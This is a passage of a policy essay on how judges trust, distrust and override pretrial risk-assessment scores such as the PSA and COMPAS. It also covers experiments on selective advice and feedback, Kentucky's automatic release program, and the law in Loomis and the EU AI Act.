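Some judges also fear blame. Judges in one of Esthappan's counties had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might appear in it the next day. Another judge said "your worst nightmare is you let someone out" and that person then hurts someone. This fear should make decisions worse by the law's standard, because it leads judges to detain people for reasons other than their risk. But it may also help. Judge Thomas prepared more carefully for hearings so that the public wouldn't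 think a judge was inattentive.

### Which scores judges distrust

The judges most often said they doubted low scores for people accused of serious crimes. In *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want*, a Verge report on Esthappan's research, Feiner (2024) singles out rape and domestic violence. Judges thought a man accused of attacking his partner could be dangerous even without a long record, and they knew a mistake in such a case could damage their reputation.

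The mismatch comes from how the PSA assigns points. A 40-year-old with no record who is arrested for beating his wife has no points for failure to appear or new arrest, so he gets the lowest score on both main scales, below the young shoplifter in the earlier example. The violent charge gives him two points toward the violence flag, too few to trigger it. The designers of some local frameworks evidently share the judges' concern. Mecklenburg County, for example, made its recommendations stricter for domestic violence charges.

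Judges react similarly to gun charges. Esthappan watched a judge he calls Garcia interrupt a defense lawyer who was citing his client's low score. The client was accused of battery involving a gun with an extended magazine, and Garcia ordered him detained, saying the charge outweighed the score. This attitude may affect many decisions in Chicago. In a 2016 review of more than 1,500 cases there, which Garrett and Monahan cite, judges set bail for 98 percent of people charged with gun possession, while the tool called for it in about 5 percent of those cases.

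Judges doubt high scores too, mostly when the current charge is minor. Garcia described refusing to impose the strict conditions that pretrial staff had recommended for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, who had a high score because of a long criminal record. A judge in DeMichele and colleagues' study thought the framework's recommendation against release was counterproductive for people who keep returning to court on public nuisance charges, whom the PSA rated very likely to miss court.

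The judges distrust a low score when the charge is frightening and a high score when it is trivial, so they don't seem to prefer high or low scores in general. When the charge isn't an issue, some of them find extreme scores the most helpful. Judge Williams said she learned little from a score in the middle, because she would expect most people to score there.

Judges said less about age in the interviews. Two of Pruss's judges thought youth was an unfair predictor because police stop young people from minority groups more often. Stevenson and Doleac looked at sentences in Virginia and found leniency toward young defendants. Garcia's example concerns an older defendant, and she may well have been correcting a flaw in the tool. A tool like the PSA has a single age cutoff for predicting new arrests, at 23, so it gives a man of 62 the same points as a man of 25 with the same record. If people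 commit fewer crimes as they grow old, the older man's score will be too high.

### Whether distrust falls where the tool could help most

These doubts closely match the current offense bias that Sunstein described in the New York findings. New York judges also made their largest prediction errors on defendants at the extremes of risk. This is the best support in the interviews for the idea that judges resist a tool most where its advantage is largest.

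A judge who detains a man accused of domestic violence despite a low score may be worried that he will attack one particular woman, while the score mainly reflects his chance of missing court or being arrested for anything. The PSA has a separate flag for violence, but it was a weak predictor in New Mexico, so the tool may have little advantage over the judge in the cases that worry her. Garcia, by contrast, may have fully believed that the 62-year-old would be arrested again but thought that a tenth of a gram of crack couldn't justify electronic monitoring. If so, more accurate predictions wouldn't have changed her mind.

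Judges' stated distrust may also be a poor guide to how often they depart from the recommendations. In an earlier national survey by DeMichele's team, which Esthappan cites, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, but 79 percent said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations, so some apparently follow advice they doubt. Others may praise a tool whose scores merely match their own judgment. One of the PSA judges guessed that judges are right 50 percent of the time, the tool 60 percent, and the two together 80 percent. DeMichele and colleagues didn't test this, and the pooled experiments on people and AI give little reason to expect such a large gain from combining the two.

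To find out whether judges make worse decisions when they distrust a tool, researchers would need to compare the judges' choices with the tool's ranking at the same release rate, separately for each kind of case. Angelova and colleagues came closest when they divided defendants by the seriousness of the charge, and most judges did worse than the tool in every group. But they didn't ask the judges which scores they distrusted, and the interview studies didn't follow the defendants. The selective labels problem is also likely to be worst for rape and other charges that frighten judges. If nearly every judge detains men accused of rape whatever their scores, there will be few released defendants whose conduct could show whether the low scores were right.

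## Rules that give the tool more or less influence

A court system that wants more benefit from its risk tool can change what the judge sees, make it harder for her to disagree, show her how her decisions turned out, or take some decisions away from her. The table lists seven such rules, which courts can combine.

| Rule | Obstacle it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show a score only | The judge weighs the recorded facts badly | She may misread the score or ignore it |
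| Attach a recommendation | She doesn't know what the score implies, or fears blame for leniency | It includes someone else's view of how much risk is acceptable |
| Require written reasons for overrides | She overrides out of habit | Paperwork, and fewer good overrides |
| Show the score only in some cases | She follows the tool in the wrong cases | The tool can't help in the other cases |
| Give judges feedback | They rarely learn how their decisions turned out | The court has to track outcomes and report them fairly |
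| Release low-risk people automatically | Judges reject recommendations to release | More missed court dates |
| Limit discretion for judges who override badly | Their overrides add errors | Lost independence, sometimes for the wrong judges |

### Scores, recommendations and reasons

Showing judges a score alone is inexpensive and leaves their discretion intact, but it works only if they read and understand the score. A better layout may help. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment*, by the behavioral design group ideas42, concludes that redesigning New York City's report can lead judges to use its recommendation more and detain fewer people.

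A recommendation can influence judges beyond the score itself, as it did under Kentucky's 2011 law, so its content matters more. If a county sets its cutoffs badly, as Dane County may have done, a more persuasive recommendation will carry the mistake into more decisions.

The evidence on requiring written reasons is weaker. Philadelphia's trial can't separate the effect of asking for reasons from the effect of the grid. In Kentucky, a judge could meet the requirement by writing only "flight risk".

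The effect of requiring judges to give reasons for overriding the tool probably depends largely on what counts as a reason. A judge who knows about a threat to a witness can write that down in one sentence, while a judge with only a hunch will struggle to say anything specific. Requiring a checkable fact should therefore discourage bad overrides more than good ones. If a stock phrase is enough, the rule mostly adds paperwork, and Virginia's judges already oppose having to explain why they deny low-risk people alternatives to incarceration.

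### Showing the score only in some cases

If a score improves decisions in some cases and worsens them in others, a court could show it only where it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County trial to estimate how showing the PSA changed the judge's errors at each combination of scores. They then searched for the display rule that would have produced the fewest errors, treating unnecessary cash bail and a new crime after release on a signature bond as equally bad. They considered only rules that moved in one direction as scores rose, which excluded odd ones such as showing the PSA at levels 2 and 5 but not in between.

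Under the best rule, the judge saw the PSA only when both main scores were relatively high and the violence flag was set. This lowered the error rate by one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

Only about 300 of the 1,891 defendants had the flag, and the rule would have prevented roughly 19 errors among them. That would be a worthwhile improvement for those defendants, but the numbers are small and the data are interim. A rule that researchers choose because it did best in one set of cases also tends to do worse in the next.

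Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated when the judge should follow the PSA. They assumed the worst about defendants whose behavior nobody could observe, so the rule would replace the judge's decision only on strong evidence. The rule again selected flagged defendants with high scores, and the gain was only four cases in 1,000.

If a real court showed only high scores, a judge who knew this could also infer from a missing score that the defendant isn't among the riskiest. The trial can't show how she would react, because it withheld scores based only on whether the case number was odd.

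### Letting the judge's own estimate decide

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a version of the tool that shows its risk score only when the score is likely to be more accurate than the user's own estimate. The user first estimates a defendant's risk without help. A second algorithm, called the advising policy, then compares that estimate with the risk score and the facts of the case to determine whether to show the score. The user can then revise the estimate.

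To train the policy, Noti and Chen used 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without help in an earlier experiment. They labeled a prediction "advise" if the risk score was closer than the person's prediction to what the defendant did, and "don't advise" otherwise. A third of the predictions were labeled "advise". The policy learned to predict these labels from the case, the score and the person's prediction.

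They then recruited 1,096 people online and asked each to predict whether 50 defendants would break the terms of their release. The score in the table is 1 − (prediction − outcome)², as in Green and Chen's first experiment. A prediction above 30 percent counts as calling the defendant high-risk.

| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Score | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
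| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Every time | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the policy chose | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The last row is an upper limit that no court could reach, because reaching it would require knowing what the defendant will do. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

People did better with selective advice than with constant advice, but their performance was still modest. About a third of the defendants broke the terms of their release, so answering 30 percent every time would have scored about 0.78, as much as the group with the learned policy. Noti and Chen say this group performed as well as the algorithm, partly because it did better on a second measure, which doesn't square the errors. But that measure favors extreme answers, and predicting no risk for every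 defendant would have scored about 0.67 on it, more than any group in the experiment.

The policy also made people more lenient. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the defendants who went on to break the terms of their release. This is probably because of how the policy was trained. A score lower than the person's estimate is closer to the truth whenever the defendant complies, and most defendants do, so the policy would learn to show mostly reassuring scores. A court more worried about mistaken releases would have to train the policy differently.

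The scarcity effect may be Noti and Chen's most useful finding for courts. Among people who saw the algorithm's prediction at random times, those who happened to see it less often followed it more closely. People who saw it every time moved only 32 percent of the way toward it on average, compared with 81 percent for those with the learned policy. The experiment can't establish why these two groups differed so much, but a judge who sees a score in every case may well start to ignore it.

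Selective advice of this kind would require the judge to record her own estimate before seeing any advice, which would add a step to a hearing that often lasts five minutes. The participants were online workers who saw only a short description. Nobody knows whether a policy could learn to identify when a judge's private information makes her the better predictor.

### Feedback on results

Judges who never see their own records can't tell whether their overrides help. Dobbie and Yang (2020) registered a Texas trial, *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, to test whether feedback changes bail decisions, especially for young and minority defendants. They planned to randomly assign half of about 50 judges to receive two kinds of feedback. Public report cards would list how many people each judge detained, the average cash bail and the racial gaps in both. Private reports would give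 the judge's release rate, the share of released defendants who avoided a new arrest, and personal tips.

According to a project description from the William T. Grant Foundation, the judges handled felony cases in Harris, Bexar, Travis and Dallas counties. They would get an email every month or two, and the researchers would track whether they opened the reports. The trial was due to end in December 2022, but its registry entry lists no results.

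Dobbie and Yang (2022) planned a later, larger trial, *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York*, that would give only private feedback. The study was due to include about 180 judges in New York State and in Dallas and Bexar counties, and to run from March 2023 to March 2025. That entry lists no results either.

In January 2026, Dobbie presented findings from a five-year experiment. The Brown Daily Herald's *Judges' awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities* (2026) reports that many judges in two court systems misjudged their own release rates and the racial gaps in them. Training and accurate statistics largely corrected these beliefs, but the judges' decisions stayed the same. The newspaper doesn't name the courts, so the findings may not come from either registered trial. The Russell Sage Foundation describes a wider project by Yang and Dobbie in several states,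 which also tests giving judges objective information about risk and a checklist to slow them down.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes information alone will improve decisions, but it doesn't directly test feedback about a risk tool. A judge can accept that she releases fewer Black defendants and still believe each decision was right. Telling her what happened to the people she released against the tool's advice would challenge her predictions more directly.

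*Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime* (Harrington, Murdock and Shaffer, 2026) surveyed prosecutors, who underestimated how much violent rearrest declines with age and overestimated how much it rises with criminal history. Prosecutors with more accurate beliefs had both less violent rearrest and less incarceration in their quasi-randomly assigned cases. But these prosecutors may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, so the study doesn't show that correcting someone's beliefs would produce the same improvement.

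A fair report on judges' performance would compare each judge with the tool at her own release rate, so that she couldn't improve her results by releasing fewer people. Public report cards that list detentions might offset judges' fear of being blamed for a release, but they could also encourage judges to make decisions that improve their statistics.

### Taking some decisions away from judges

Albright describes three conditions for automatic release under Kentucky's program. The case had to come from an ordinary new arrest, all the charges had to be on a list of mostly minor, nonviolent and nonsexual misdemeanors, and the defendant's combined PSA score had to be below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. About 21 percent of cases qualified. The charge condition excluded far more people than the score condition did, so eligibility depended largely on the offense and less on the predicted risk.

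Before the program, judges released 20 percent of eligible people without any financial condition. The program raised that share by 50 percentage points and eliminated 63 percent of the money bail in this group. Kentucky's earlier recommendation had eliminated only about 22 percent of money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants, who included people facing more serious charges.

For each additional missed court date, the program spared eligible people a total of 26 days in jail. That is about 21 fewer hours in jail per eligible arrest. Someone who thinks a missed date is less harmful than 26 days of detention should consider this a good trade.

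Missed court dates and rearrests rose mainly because automatic release replaced money bail. Some eligible people would otherwise have received unsecured bail, which they would owe only if they misbehaved. Automatic release got them out faster and hardly changed their behavior. Of the people who would have faced money bail, 47 percent got out within a day but would otherwise have stayed in jail longer. However, 12 percent of those in this group who would have come to court missed a date, and 4.6 percent of those who would have avoided a new arrest were rearrested. Albright estimates that ending money bail spared ten people a longer stay in jail for each additional rearrest.

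Kentucky's Supreme Court expanded the program in April 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy (2020), which favors bail reform, argued from the results that releasing more people doesn't compromise public safety. The results are weak evidence for this because the pandemic also changed daily life, policing and the courts.

A court could instead restrict only the judges who override badly, which would leave alone judges like the minority who did better than the tool in the study by Angelova and colleagues. But these judges are hard to identify, because part of any judge's record is luck, some judges have too few cases to assess reliably, and a fair comparison would require cases to be assigned quasi-randomly.

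A court can limit discretion by type of case without having to rate its judges, and Rambachan's simulations supported doing this for defendants with very high or very low risk. But the evidence for both kinds of limit comes from past decisions, and judges might behave differently once a court imposed one.

### What the law allows

Any binding rule has to fit the law on how courts may use risk scores. The best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

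Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated due process because he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, it judged him by group data instead of as an individual, and it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use the scores. They cannot use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. They must also explain other factors that independently support the sentence.

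The court barred judges from using scores to decide who goes to prison but allowed scores to help divert low-risk people from it. Those two rules are hard to reconcile unless the court meant that scores may count more readily in a defendant's favor than against. Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders is also meant to divert people from prison.

These limits leave little room for high scores to improve decisions, because a judge can most easily satisfy the ruling when the tool hasn't changed her mind. Loomis's sentence survived the appeal partly because the trial judge said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS.

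The court also required every COMPAS report to carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities. A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings won't work because they don't indicate how strong the criticisms are and judges can't evaluate the tool themselves. It adds that people tend to anchor on a number even when they know it is weak. Christopher Slobogin raised a similar doubt in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report republished by Urban Milwaukee. He said that, other things being equal, a high score will make someone much less likely to avoid prison.

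Court records show that judges in many places often override algorithmic recommendations, contrary to the comment's other claim that people rarely defy them. The better criticism is that a judge can't learn from a general warning which scores to doubt, so the warning could make her discount accurate scores as much as misleading ones.

The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight. It treats AI systems that help judges apply the law to a case as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. An amendment postponed this duty to December 2027, and it is debatable whether a simple points checklist would count as AI under the Act. The duty is meant to stop people from following the tool uncritically, so it does not address judges who ignore good predictions.

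US states set their own bail rules, and Albright notes that most reforms still rely on judges' discretion. In *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (October 2026), the R Street Institute, a think tank, urged states to require a validated tool at the earliest bail decision but never to detain anyone on its prediction alone. It links to New Jersey's statute as a model for requiring a tool and to California's for checking its accuracy periodically. It also favors letting jail or pretrial staff release eligible people before a judge sees them, which is close to what Kentucky did.

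Rules that tie detention to a score have met more resistance. LEO Weekly, a Louisville newspaper, describes a Kentucky bill that would have based detention on a risk assessment. A group of circuit judges and the ACLU opposed the bill, and it never got out of committee. Illinois abolished money bail in 2023, which limited judges' discretion without relying on a score. A study that Albright cites found that daily jail populations there fell by 16 to 18 percent, less than expected.

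### Whether the rules should bind

Those who want judges to make the final decision argue that a defendant should be able to tell someone why the formula is wrong about him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges to disregard scores that don't fit the individual. It quoted guidance that corrections staff should expect to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, and noted that sentencing has aims besides preventing reoffending, such as retribution. R Street argues that a tool shouldn't replace individualized judgment.

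*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with evidence from 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The researchers found simple formulas that described most of each magistrate's decisions, then looked for decisions that no good formula could explain. These made up 2 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers checked a sample of them by hand, and every one involved an error in the records, charges from outside the county, or details missing from the data. A binding rule would have applied the wrong facts to some of these defendants. The researchers conclude that defendants will always need a human who can correct such mistakes.

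The same study also supports the case for binding rules. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. The second figure is surprisingly low because magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all cases, so two decisions picked at random would agree about 71 percent of the time. The matching may have given extra weight to unusual magistrates or cases, so 55 percent may not be typical. Even so, two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger, and individual circumstances seem unlikely to justify that.

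Albright recounts that earlier reforms had convinced the activists behind the Illinois law that judges wouldn't use their powers sparingly, so the activists sought "bright-line rules" that took some of those powers away. The size of the effect in Kentucky supports their case for binding rules, since automatic release there changed far more decisions than advice had. They would answer the argument about individual hearings by saying that a judge who decides from a report in a few minutes isn't giving the defendant much of a hearing.

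Voters can remove judges, but this accountability is not clearly an advantage over a formula. Judges facing competitive elections detained more high-risk people, with hardly any change in misconduct. A legislature that writes a release rule is also accountable to voters, and it has to state openly how much risk it will accept, which a judge does not have to do.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override tools but that researchers know little about when this improves decisions, so neither side has good evidence about which overrides to keep. In the meantime, a state can treat release and detention differently. Automatic release doesn't take away anyone's liberty without a hearing, and Kentucky could still send defendants with violent charges or high scores to a judge. Automatic detention would jail some people because of a wrong date or someone else's conviction in their file,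 and no one could let them out.
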